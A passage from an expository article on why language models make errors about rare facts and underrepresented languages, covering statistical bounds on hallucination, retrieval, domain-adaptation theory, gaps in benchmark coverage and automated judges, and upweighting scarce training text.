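This result complicates the earlier explanation that a model gets rare facts wrong because it never learned them. But it covers only facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, so it is weak evidence about a birthday that appears in a single obituary. Li found that reasoning helped most in the middle tiers and not at all in tier 7, as one would expect if models have not stored the rarest facts.

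In longer answers, a model can avoid errors about obscure subjects by writing less about them. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared 600 subjects and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced 39% of the recorded facts about the most popular ones and 24% about the least popular. The share of its statements that were correct barely changed, at 79% and 76%. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which tested long-form writing, found a much larger drop in accuracy, with GPT-5 scoring between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. A request for a long text may lead a model to write more than it has reliable information for. The scoring may also exaggerate the drop, because there are fewer sources for checking statements about obscure subjects.

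### Estimating how much a corpus leaves out

A statistical argument shows why models should make errors about facts that are missing from their training text, and roughly how many. It starts from a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose that a sample contains $N$ statements and someone draws one more from the same source. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the sample doesn't contain it is

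$$\widehat{M}=\frac{\text{number of statements that occur exactly once in the sample}}{N}$$

To see why, take one statement out of the sample at random and treat it as the new draw. The remaining $N-1$ statements lack it exactly when it occurred only once, and the chance of picking such a statement is $\widehat{M}$. More formally, if statement $i$ has probability $p_i$, then

$$E[\widehat{M}]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}, \qquad E[\text{unseen probability}]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}$$

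The two sums differ by at most $1/N$, which is negligible for a large corpus.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) applied this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement. They considered a model that had only been pretrained, on text with no false statements, and made two main assumptions.

The model is calibrated in the sense that if it generates each statement in a group with the same probability, those statements have that probability on average in the source of the training text. This is different from calibration of the model's confidence in an answer.

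The facts are also *arbitrary*, meaning they follow no pattern, so the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. An example of an arbitrary fact is what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose 20% of what the source produces is missing from the training text. A calibrated model must then give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements, so it can't only repeat its training text. But it cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. The hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that occur once in the training text minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small.

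### From judging answers to generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". It linked generating an answer to judging whether a given answer is valid.

Let $V$ be the set of valid answers and $E$ the set of errors. Half of the answers to be judged come from the training distribution $p$, which produces only valid ones, and half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities $\hat p$ serve as the judge, which accepts an answer $x$ if $\hat p(x)>1/|E|$. Let $A$ be the set of accepted answers and $\delta=|\hat p(A)-p(A)|$, a measure of miscalibration. If the judge is wrong at a rate $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$, the model generates errors at a rate of at least

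$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The proof is short. The judge can accept an error or reject a valid answer, and each kind of case makes up half the test:

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}=\frac{|E\cap A|}{|E|}+p(\text{not }A)$$

Every accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so the first term is at most $\hat p(E\cap A)$. The second term is at most $\hat p(\text{not }A)+\delta$. The rejected answers consist of errors, with total probability $\hat p(E\setminus A)$, and valid answers, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$ and so with a total of at most $|V|/|E|$. Adding these up gives

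$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}\le \hat p(E\cap A)+\hat p(E\setminus A)+\frac{|V|}{|E|}+\delta=\text{err}+\frac{|V|}{|E|}+\delta$$

A model must generate errors if its probabilities don't separate valid answers from invalid ones. No model can separate them for arbitrary facts, so the error rate depends on the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data.

### The birthday example

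Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears there only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of questions drawn from the same mix of people will concern someone whose birthday the corpus never gives. The model can only guess among 365 dates, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate from these questions alone is

$$0.20\times\frac{364}{365}\approx 19.9\%$$

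The number of people whose birthdays appear once in the corpus matters because it indicates how many other people's birthdays the corpus leaves out. The people who appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since it may have memorised all of their dates.

The theorem by Kalai and colleagues includes a margin for chance. With $s$ for the share of facts seen once and $|E_c|$ for the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

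$$\text{err}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

With 100 million birthday statements, perfect calibration and $s=0.20$, the floor on the error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With one million statements it is about 8%, because the formula subtracts a larger safety margin for smaller samples. The floor can't be much higher than 20%, since the researchers also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about $s$.

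"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a May 2025 test in which DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### Limits of the argument

Hallucination is not inevitable in finished products, because they need not meet the bound's calibration requirement. A system that answered "I don't know" to everything would not meet it, and would make no errors. Training after pretraining can make a model say "I don't know" more often, although Kalai and colleagues argue that tests which reward guessing work against this.

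The argument also assumes that users ask about facts in the same proportions as those facts appear in the corpus. Users who mostly ask about obscure people will see more errors than the bound suggests.

The statistical argument also does not explain all errors about rare facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear several times. Yet BLOOM got three quarters of questions wrong when about ten training documents were relevant. Limited storage and the weak effect of rare text on training are more likely causes of those errors.

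Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that the argument works without calibration. They looked at the probability $g(U)$ that a model gives to all statements outside its training text, whatever the reason. If at most $K$ statements are true and all $|U|$ unseen statements are equally likely to be among them, each has a chance of at most $K/|U|$ of being true. From this they proved that the hallucination rate $g(H)$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails),

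$$g(H)\;\ge\; g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right)$$

If $K$ is a millionth of $|U|$ and $\delta$ is 1%, at least 99.99% of the probability outside the training text falls on false statements. The formula does not include the size of the training text. Adding more text can help by turning unseen facts into seen ones, but it does not improve the model's guesses about facts that remain unseen.

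The argument now depends entirely on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is wrong in many fields. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that under this assumption no learning method could make a scientific discovery. They instead assume that the training data makes some unseen statements more plausible than others. If each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a language model that proposes them should make about one discovery for every false statement.

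They then trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects, and compared the proposals with results from after the training cutoff. The models recovered some of these results exactly, and recovered more when a larger share of their training facts appeared only once. A model trained on rare facts can therefore produce correct new statements as well as false ones, if the subject has patterns to learn.

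### Rare combinations of familiar parts

Many unusual cases combine familiar parts. A thousand medical conditions can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so most combinations will never appear in any corpus. A doctor can often treat a patient with an unfamiliar combination by working from what is known about each condition.

The theorem does not cover such cases. Its proof assumes that the training text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true, but text about each condition does give clues about the pair. In a simpler example from Kalai and Vempala, a model may never have seen the statement that 572 is less than 120,523, but it can learn the rule from other numbers. Errors about such combinations have no statistical lower bound, so a better model could avoid them with the same training text, though it is not guaranteed to.

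Badhe and colleagues describe MIMIC-RD, a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even when the prompt listed the relevant signs. Signs such as fatigue or joint pain are common individually, and often only their combination points to a rare disease. Missing information about the patient can't explain these errors, but the models may have learned too little about the diseases. The study therefore does not cleanly separate failure to recognize rare combinations from failure to know rare facts.

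A letter-counting task better separates errors caused by missing data from errors caused by a model's method. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The two models probably had similar training data, so the improvement came from the method. The same method would not have produced Adam Kalai's birthday, because a birthday can't be worked out by reasoning.

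Some combinations involve an arbitrary fact that can't be inferred from their parts. For example, two drugs that are safe separately may be dangerous together because of a reaction that no description of either drug would suggest. A model then needs text about that particular pair, and the statistical argument applies again.

### Looking facts up

A model can look up rare facts instead of memorising them. In *retrieval*, a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the question before the model answers. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the right Wikipedia passage, accuracy rose most on questions about rare facts, and the models did better on these than on questions about common ones, reversing the usual pattern. An ordinary keyword search also helped most with rare facts, though it sometimes found the wrong passages.

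Mallen and colleagues compared GPT-3's answers with and without retrieval on their 14,000 questions. The table shows the share of questions with each outcome.

| | Correct with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without retrieval | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without retrieval | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected more answers than it made wrong, for a net gain of 7 points. The retrieved passage contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval corrected an answer, but in only 14% of the cases where it made one wrong. Most of the answers it made wrong were about popular subjects, which GPT-3 could already answer. The researchers therefore used retrieval only for less popular subjects, which raised the best accuracy by another 5 points, to 46.5%. These rates are out of date because newer systems can search several times and compare sources, but a system still needs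 a source that contains the answer.

Sources about rare subjects are often thin as well. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a retrieval system on questions about images, with Wikipedia and Wikidata as its sources. The system answered 74% of questions correctly when the subject's page had more than 10,000 views a month and 41% when it had fewer than 100. People reviewed 1,200 of the failures. In 26%, the subject had no entry in the sources. In another 12%, the search missed an existing entry, and in 8% the search found the right passage but the model still answered wrongly. Missing entries thus caused more than twice as many failures as better searching could fix.

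Another 15% of the failures involved questions that required combining several facts. Retrieval is less useful for rare combinations in general, because there may be a page about each part but none about the combination, so the model still has to put the parts together.

A wider web search would find some of the missing subjects, but the founding year of a village school may exist only on a plaque or in a parish register. The shortage is worse in low-resource languages. If a fact about Kenya has been written down at all, it may be easier to find in English because the Swahili Wikipedia is so small.

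A search-augmented model should decline to answer when its sources don't contain the answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models declined fewer of the unanswerable ones. The study did not test rare facts separately, and its closest category is questions whose answer nobody knows, such as the winner of a future World Cup. On those questions, search lowered the average rate of correctly declining from 65.0% to 60.4%.

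That drop comes entirely from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of declining to answer fell from 80.5% to 35.6%. The other eight declined about 63% of the time on average, with or without search, so they still tried to answer more than a third of these questions. Models declined more reliably when the search results included evidence that a question had no answer. Such evidence will rarely exist for an obscure subject, because few people write pages noting that a fact is unrecorded.

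## Why lack of overlap limits what can be concluded

A developer who has tested a model mostly in English may want to know how accurate it will be when half its users write in Swahili. If the test data contain enough Swahili, the developer can statistically adjust the results for the new mix of languages. If they contain none, no calculation on those data can give the answer, because every possible Swahili accuracy fits them equally well. The developer then has to assume something about how similarly the model handles the two languages.

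### Reweighting scarce examples

Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift by giving the data the same mix as the inputs in use. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the weight of an example as its probability in use divided by its probability in training. The estimated error rate in use is then a weighted average over the $n$ examples:

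$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}, \qquad \widehat{\text{err}}_{\text{use}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(x_i)$$

Here $\ell(x_i)$ is 1 if the model gets example $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The method works because multiplying $P_{\text{train}}(x)$ by $w(x)$ gives $P_{\text{use}}(x)$. Developers can use the same weights in training, so errors on scarce examples count more.

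Suppose a test set has 9,900 English requests and 100 Swahili ones, while users will send equal numbers of each. If the requests are typical of their language, the weights are

$$w_{\text{English}}=\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 0.505, \qquad w_{\text{Swahili}}=\frac{0.5}{0.01}=50$$

A model that gets 90% of the English requests and 60% of the Swahili ones right has an unweighted accuracy of 89.7% on this test set. The weighted accuracy of 75% is the better forecast.

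The correction costs precision, since half of the estimate now depends on 100 requests. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(5{,}000+5{,}000)^2}{9{,}900\times 0.505^2+100\times 50^2}\approx 396$$

The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 396 unweighted requests, although the test set has 10,000. Its margin of error is roughly 5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the plain average.

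More English data would hardly help. Increasing the English requests to 99,900, with the same 100 in Swahili, would raise the effective sample size from 396 to just under 400. Adding another 100 Swahili requests instead would raise it to 784.

With no Swahili requests, the Swahili weight is 0.5 divided by zero, which is undefined. Johansson and colleagues note that importance weighting is imprecise when some inputs seen in use are very rare in training, and does not apply when they are absent. Software may not warn of this, because it computes weights only for the examples it has. Here those examples are all English, so they have the same weight. If the program rescales the weights to average 1, as many do, it will report the English accuracy of 90% as the corrected estimate for all users.

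### Two rules that fit the same data

Swahili speakers count the hours of the day from about six in the morning, so *saa moja*, literally "hour one", means seven o'clock. One rule for setting an alarm could use the hour the speaker names, whatever the language. Another could do the same in English but shift the hour by six in Swahili. Both rules handle every English request correctly, so no amount of English data can show that the second is right.

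Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a short general proof. Let $A$ be a set of inputs that never occur in training but do occur in use. Take two rules for the correct answer that agree everywhere outside $A$ and disagree on every input in $A$. The training data are the same under both rules, so a learning method produces the same model $f$ either way. On each input in $A$, the model is wrong under at least one of the rules. Its two error rates therefore satisfy

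$$\text{err}_1(f)+\text{err}_2(f)\;\ge\;P_{\text{use}}(A)$$

and at least one of them is $P_{\text{use}}(A)/2$ or more. If half of all requests fall in $A$, then under one of the rules the model gets at least a quarter of all requests wrong. Zhao mentions a way around this, which is to let the learning method reject the new inputs instead of answering.

Language models are often in a slightly better position. They see some Swahili text during pretraining, even when nearly all the examples with correct answers are in English. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied this situation, in which a learner has questions and answers from the training distribution but only questions from the distribution in use. They considered three assumptions:

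- **Covariate shift:** the correct answer to any given input is the same in training and in use.
- **Similar inputs:** any two of the classifiers that the learner might choose disagree about equally often on training inputs and on inputs in use.
- **A shared rule:** at least one of those classifiers has a low error rate on both.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared rule are enough together. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. Given covariate shift and only one of the two conditions, every learning method has some yes-or-no problems on which it does no better than a coin toss at least half the time. This holds however much data the method has, as long as none of the answers come from the distribution in use.

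One of their constructions shows why it helps so little to assume covariate shift, meaning that each input has the same answer in training and in use. Points lie along a line, with the odd-numbered ones occurring only in training and the even-numbered ones only in use. A classifier that divides the line at a single cut-off can barely distinguish the two sets. All the training points have the answer "no", and the points in use could all be "no" or all be "yes". Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no point occurs in both sets and so no point can have two different answers. The assumption therefore doesn't determine the answer for an input that was absent from training.

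Reweighting can even do harm, although it helps in another of their examples. In that example, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and inputs in use lie between 0.9 and 1. The correct answer in training is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" everywhere else. The classifier must choose a cut-off and answer "yes" below it and "no" above it. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which is wrong for only a tenth of the training inputs but for every input in use. Reweighting moves the cut-off to 1 and corrects all of those errors.

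Now suppose the correct answer for the inputs in use is "no". The learner's data are the same, but ordinary training now gets every input in use right and reweighting gets every one wrong. The covariate shift assumption fails here, and the learner cannot detect the failure without some answers from the distribution in use.

A tiny amount of overlap does not remove the difficulty. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assumed covariate shift, a very close relation between the two distributions, and a small set of candidate classifiers, including one that makes no errors in use. They showed that even then, the amount of data a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they also found that in some settings most of the data can be unlabelled inputs from the distribution in use, which are often much cheaper to obtain than answers.

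All these results concern the worst case. They allow the correct answers on unseen inputs to follow any rule, including rules that no human language would have. They prove that no method can guarantee success from English data alone, but a particular model may still do well in Swahili.

### Overlap in text with many features

Whether two sets of inputs overlap depends on how much detail the comparison includes. An English request and a Swahili request may have the same length and topic but no words in common.

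D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, analysed this problem for studies that compare treated and untreated people. The same mathematics applies to training inputs and inputs in use. Mix the two kinds in equal numbers, and let $e(x)$ be the probability that an input with features $x$ came from training. *Strict overlap* requires this probability to stay away from 0 and 1 by some fixed margin $\eta$:

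$$\eta\le e(x)\le 1-\eta$$

The best possible guess about where an input came from is right with probability $e(x)$ or $1-e(x)$, whichever is larger. So under strict overlap, no classifier can tell the two kinds apart with accuracy above $1-\eta$, which gives a practical test for overlap. For example, if software can separate English from Swahili requests 99.9% of the time, $\eta$ is at most 0.001 and the raw text has almost no overlap.

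Small differences between training inputs and inputs in use add up as the number of features grows. In an invented example, inputs have independent yes-or-no features, each present in 60% of training inputs and 40% of inputs in use. The last column shows the result of applying importance weighting to 10,000 training examples.

| Number of features | Best accuracy at telling training inputs from inputs in use | Effective sample size |
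|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 8,571 |
| 10 | 73% | 2,141 |
| 20 | 81% | 458 |
| 50 | 92% | about 4 |

Although no single feature differs much between the two kinds of input, with 50 features the 10,000 examples provide only about as much information as four. D'Amour and colleagues prove more generally that if strict overlap holds with a fixed margin, the average new information each feature gives about an input's origin must shrink towards zero as features are added. Real text is unlikely to meet that condition, because spelling, vocabulary, topic and style all give clues to its origin.

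Ignoring some features increases overlap. If the comparison leaves out the language of a request and keeps only its meaning, an English and a Swahili request for the time become the same input. But this is safe only if the ignored features don't affect the correct answer. For the alarm request, the language does matter, because "hour one" means different times in English and Swahili. D'Amour and colleagues describe the same conflict in medical and social research, where measuring more about people makes a fair comparison more plausible but overlap less plausible.

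### Accuracy for people a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark can also lack overlap with the people who will use a model. Let $p$ be the share of users that it leaves out, $A_{\text{in}}$ the accuracy for the users it represents, and $A_{\text{out}}$ the accuracy for the rest. The accuracy for everyone is $A_{\text{all}}=(1-p)A_{\text{in}}+pA_{\text{out}}$, so the benchmark overstates it by

$$A_{\text{in}}-A_{\text{all}}=p\,(A_{\text{in}}-A_{\text{out}})$$

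Huang derived this decomposition for the average effect of a treatment, such as the cash grants in northern Uganda. The error is the share of the population left out multiplied by how much those people differ from the rest.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a benchmark leaves out 10% of users because it has no questions in their languages. The model answers correctly 85% of the time for the other users and 50% of the time for the omitted ones. Average accuracy across all users is then 81.5%, so the benchmark's 85% is 3.5 points too high for users overall and 35 points too high for the omitted users. If the omitted users were only 1% of the total, the benchmark would overstate average accuracy by about a third of a point, but it would still overstate theirs by 35 points.

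In practice, the 50% figure is unknown because the benchmark doesn't measure it. One cautious response is to assume that accuracy for the omitted users could be anything from 0% to 100%, which puts the average for all users between 76.5% and 86.5%. Huang points out that such ranges become very wide as the omitted share grows. For the omitted users alone, the range is still 0% to 100%, so this method provides no information about their accuracy.

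A developer can also calculate how different the omitted users would have to be to change a decision. With the numbers above, average accuracy falls below 80% only if accuracy for the omitted users is below 35%. A developer who needs 80% overall can then judge whether accuracy that low is plausible.

Huang applied this kind of reasoning to the Ugandan grants. Among participants, the grants led to 337 more hours of vocational training. Weighting the participants to match the wider region on characteristics such as age and education lowered the estimate to 207 hours. Canceling that remaining effect would require that the study left out 37% of the population and that the difference between those people and the rest explained 37% of the variation in the grants' effect. For cash earnings, 18% on both counts would be enough, so that finding is less secure.

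Researchers can also narrow their claim to the population that the data represent, which is sound but changes the question they are answering. For example, an average score over the languages in Global MMLU fairly summarizes performance on those languages only.

Huang also explains that when participants are much alike, the effect varies little among them, so the result seems robust but applies to fewer people outside the study. Similarly, a benchmark limited to a few similar languages could give very consistent scores that hold for few other languages.

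### Languages missing from benchmarks and from checks on automated judges

Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, measured how well the languages in a benchmark represent other languages. They took four tests that people had translated into between 7 and 15 languages and extended them to 198 languages with machine translation. They then compared each model's average score in the original test's low-resource languages with its average in those of the larger set. They counted a language as low-resource if it made up more than zero but less than 0.1% of the model's training text. The table shows three of the tests, with the original languages first and the larger set second.

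| Test | XLM-R | BLOOMz | Aya-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 74.4% → 71.9% | 70.9% → 68.3% | 73.5% → 75.5% |
| Causes and effects | 66.4% → 61.7% | 63.0% → 54.3% | 82.8% → 79.8% |
| Choosing the right end of a story | 74.1% → 69.9% | 79.4% → 64.5% | 85.5% → 86.4% |

Results on the original languages overstated accuracy in seven of the nine comparisons, by as much as 14.9 points for BLOOMz on story endings. Two of the three differences for Aya-101, the newest model, went the other way. The averages for high-resource languages always changed by less than 4 points. A likely reason for the overstatement is that benchmark builders choose low-resource languages for which they can find translators, and those languages tend to have more text.

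Some of the drop may come from translation errors in the test, since machine translation is worse for languages with less text. All three models are old by 2026 standards, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date. But even 198 languages are a selection, since each one needed a working translation system. The thousands of languages without one could be even further from the benchmark average.

Many tests of written answers have a second gap in coverage. Reading thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers often use an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The score's reliability depends on how well the judge knows the language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of such work, found 650 papers that mention automated judges. Only 33 of those papers used them to evaluate output in multilingual or low-resource settings.

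In 23 of the 33 papers, researchers had compared the judge with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language, but often not in the language where a check was most needed. In one paper, researchers built a judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no check, and in three of them the judge graded answers in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. None of the 33 papers covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages covered were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

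The checks that do exist give reason for concern. According to the review, Watts and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed less with people when scoring answers in Bengali and Odia. Hada and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge in nine languages and found that it tended to give high scores when human raters disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. A judge that inflates scores most in the languages where models are weakest makes the gap with English look smaller than it is. The review covers only papers from one large archive of language-technology research, up to November 2025, so it may miss checks published elsewhere.

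### What languages have in common

Real languages differ in far less arbitrary ways than the impossibility proofs allow. Most English sentences have a Swahili translation that calls for the same answer. For example, the answer to a question about the capital of France is Paris in both languages. A model can use this if it converts a sentence and its translation into similar *internal representations*, the lists of numbers it computes from a text on the way to an answer. The representations of English and Swahili requests could then overlap even though the texts do not.

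*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives direct evidence of such sharing. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same internal features represented the ideas of smallness and opposites in all three languages, and other features determined the language of the reply. All three languages have a great deal of text, however, so the experiment does not show whether the model forms the same connections for a language with little text.

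The theory of domain adaptation gives this argument a precise form. Zhao presents a bound that Ben-David and other colleagues proved for yes-or-no questions:

$$\text{err}_{\text{use}}\;\le\;\text{err}_{\text{train}}+\tfrac{1}{2}d+\lambda$$

Here $d$ measures the differences between the two sets of inputs that the available classifiers can detect, and $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that a single classifier can have on both sets. A small $d$ corresponds to the assumption of similar inputs, and a small $\lambda$ to the assumption of a shared rule. When the inputs are a model's representations, $d$ can be small even for two languages with different words. If the English error rate is 8%, half of $d$ is 4 points and $\lambda$ is 5 points, then the Swahili error rate is at most 17%.

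A developer can estimate $d$ from Swahili text without any answers, but $\lambda$ depends on the correct Swahili answers. The bound gives conditions for accuracy to carry over, but the developer can only assume that the condition on $\lambda$ holds until somebody checks some answers.

The results on actual tasks are fairly encouraging. Rajaee and colleagues also tested languages that were absent from a model's reported training text. In these languages, accuracy was on average 18 points above chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another and 29 points above chance at recognising paraphrases. Training on English tasks alone also improved BLOOM's performance in other languages. The effect appears stronger in newer models. Claude Opus 4.8's average score in the low-resource languages of Global MMLU is only 5.5 points below its English score, even though these languages have far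 less text than English.

Rajaee and colleagues tested only languages whose script the model had seen in training, so their results are not evidence about languages with an unseen script. Some absent languages also have close relatives in the training text. A model trained on Spanish can process much of Asturian, a related language of northern Spain, but its training would help less with a language that has no such relative. The corpus may also contain some text in the supposedly absent languages.

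Facts can also fail to carry over between languages when general ability does. Goldman and colleagues (2025) built a test called ECLeKTic from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages, and asked about their contents in the other eleven. Leading models of the time struggled with these questions, even when they could answer well in the article's language. This resembles models' failure to recall a fact when a question reverses its usual order. A fact that appears only in Swahili text may be hard for a model to recall when asked in English, and vice versa. Whether a model's confidence scores carry over along with its answers is a separate question.

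### Differences that the representation misses

Two languages can also look alike inside a model because the model has lost a difference that matters. In Swahili, *saa moja* literally means "hour one" but refers to seven o'clock. A representation that kept only the literal meaning would match the English phrase perfectly and give the wrong time.

Johansson and colleagues give an example in which this failure is complete. Each input is a point in a square, and the correct answer is "yes" in the upper half and "no" in the lower half. Training inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and inputs in use fill the other two. A model may keep only a point's height or only its horizontal position. Either choice makes the two sets of inputs look identical and allows a classifier with no training errors, because the training points on the left are all in the upper half and those on the right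 are all in the lower half. In use, the classifier based on height is always right, and the one based on horizontal position is always wrong. The training data and the unlabelled inputs are not enough to tell which classifier is correct.

This happens because a representation can merge inputs that have different correct answers. Covariate shift may then hold for the original texts but fail for the representations if the merged texts occur in different proportions in training and in use. Training a model to represent two languages similarly reduces $d$ but can increase $\lambda$ without anyone noticing.

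*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) measured this kind of error on mathematics problems. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data probably included the original problems, on two sets of altered problems. One set changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic needed for the solution. The paper estimated performance on the altered problems from performance on the originals, using weights based on what various models' representations capture. The estimates were too optimistic for both sets, and by more when the logic had changed.

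They also derived a limit on how far such an estimate can be from the truth:

$$|\text{estimate}-\text{truth}|\;\le\;\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

The data determine $\sigma$, which is larger when the representation predicts the model's errors poorly, and $\nu$, which is larger when overlap is worse. The other three quantities describe what the representation leaves out. $C_Y$ is how much the missing information would help predict errors, $C_D$ is how much it would change the weights, and $\rho$ is how closely these two effects are linked. The data don't determine these three quantities, so the researcher must choose plausible values, much as Huang does for the people a study leaves out.

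The measure of overlap, $\nu^2$, is essentially the average squared weight. It is 1 when overlap is perfect and about 25 in the example with 9,900 English and 100 Swahili requests. It was close to 1 for most of the older and simpler models that Lin and colleagues used to compare the problems, even when the logic had changed. It was much larger for GPT-4.1's representation, apparently because that representation captured the change. Good overlap can therefore be a sign that a model is too weak to represent a difference.

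This is a serious concern for low-resource languages, where a model has the least text from which to learn which differences matter. The study covers only altered mathematics problems, so it does not show how large the error would be between languages.

Checking a small number of answers in the new language tests the assumption directly. If a model's true accuracy in Swahili is 50%, a random sample of 100 requests with known answers would measure it to within about 10 points. That is too rough to compare two similar models, but precise enough to reject a claim that accuracy is 85%.

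## The case for collecting the missing data

People who favour collecting data argue that only more Swahili text can make an inaccurate model accurate in Swahili. A hundred Swahili requests with known answers can show that the model is inaccurate, but they can't fix it. A system that abstains or flags a request as unfamiliar still leaves the speaker without an answer, so people who hold this view see both measures as stopgaps until someone gathers the missing text.

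On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations adopted a version of this view as a shared goal, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The goal is for an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. The organisations include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank and Masakhane, an African network of language researchers.

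The Gates Foundation's commitment, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, argues that "the barrier is no longer the technology". Its signatories call for partners to gather data with consent, open non-proprietary data to every developer, and build benchmarks that model makers use. So far the commitment is a statement of intent, with no budget or required level of accuracy, and the signatories plan to work out its governance over the coming year.

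### Drawing on scarce text more often

The cheapest step needs no new text. Developers can change how often training draws on each language. If language $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, a common rule, given in *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), draws on it with probability

$$p_i=\frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

A power $\alpha$ of 1 keeps each language's natural share, and a power of 0 gives all languages equal shares. Many papers instead report a "temperature", which is $1/\alpha$, so a temperature of 3.3 is a power of about 0.3.

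Take a corpus with 99 parts English and 1 part Swahili, and a power of 0.3. Since $99^{0.3}\approx 3.97$ and $1^{0.3}=1$, Swahili's share of training is

$$\frac{1}{3.97+1}\approx 20\%$$

If the model trains on as many tokens as the corpus contains, it goes through the Swahili text about 20 times and uses only 81% of the English text.

| Power | Swahili share of training | Passes through the Swahili text | Passes through the English text |
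|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 3.9 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 20.1% | 20.1 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 0.51 |

The rule does nothing for a language with no text, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

### What repetition costs

A model learns less from each further pass through the same text, and after enough passes it memorises the text and gets worse on new sentences. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on a single corpus for about four passes was nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text.

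Developers can usefully repeat scarce text more times in training when they mix it with plentiful text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs, many of which mixed English with a limited amount of German, French or Swahili. The best number of passes over the scarce text reached 15 to 20, depending on the amount of that text, the length of training and the size of the model. The steady supply of new English seems to keep the model from memorising the scarce text.

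They describe the fading value of repetition with a formula. If a model makes $r$ passes through $D$ tokens, the repeated text is worth about as much as

$$D\left[1+r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

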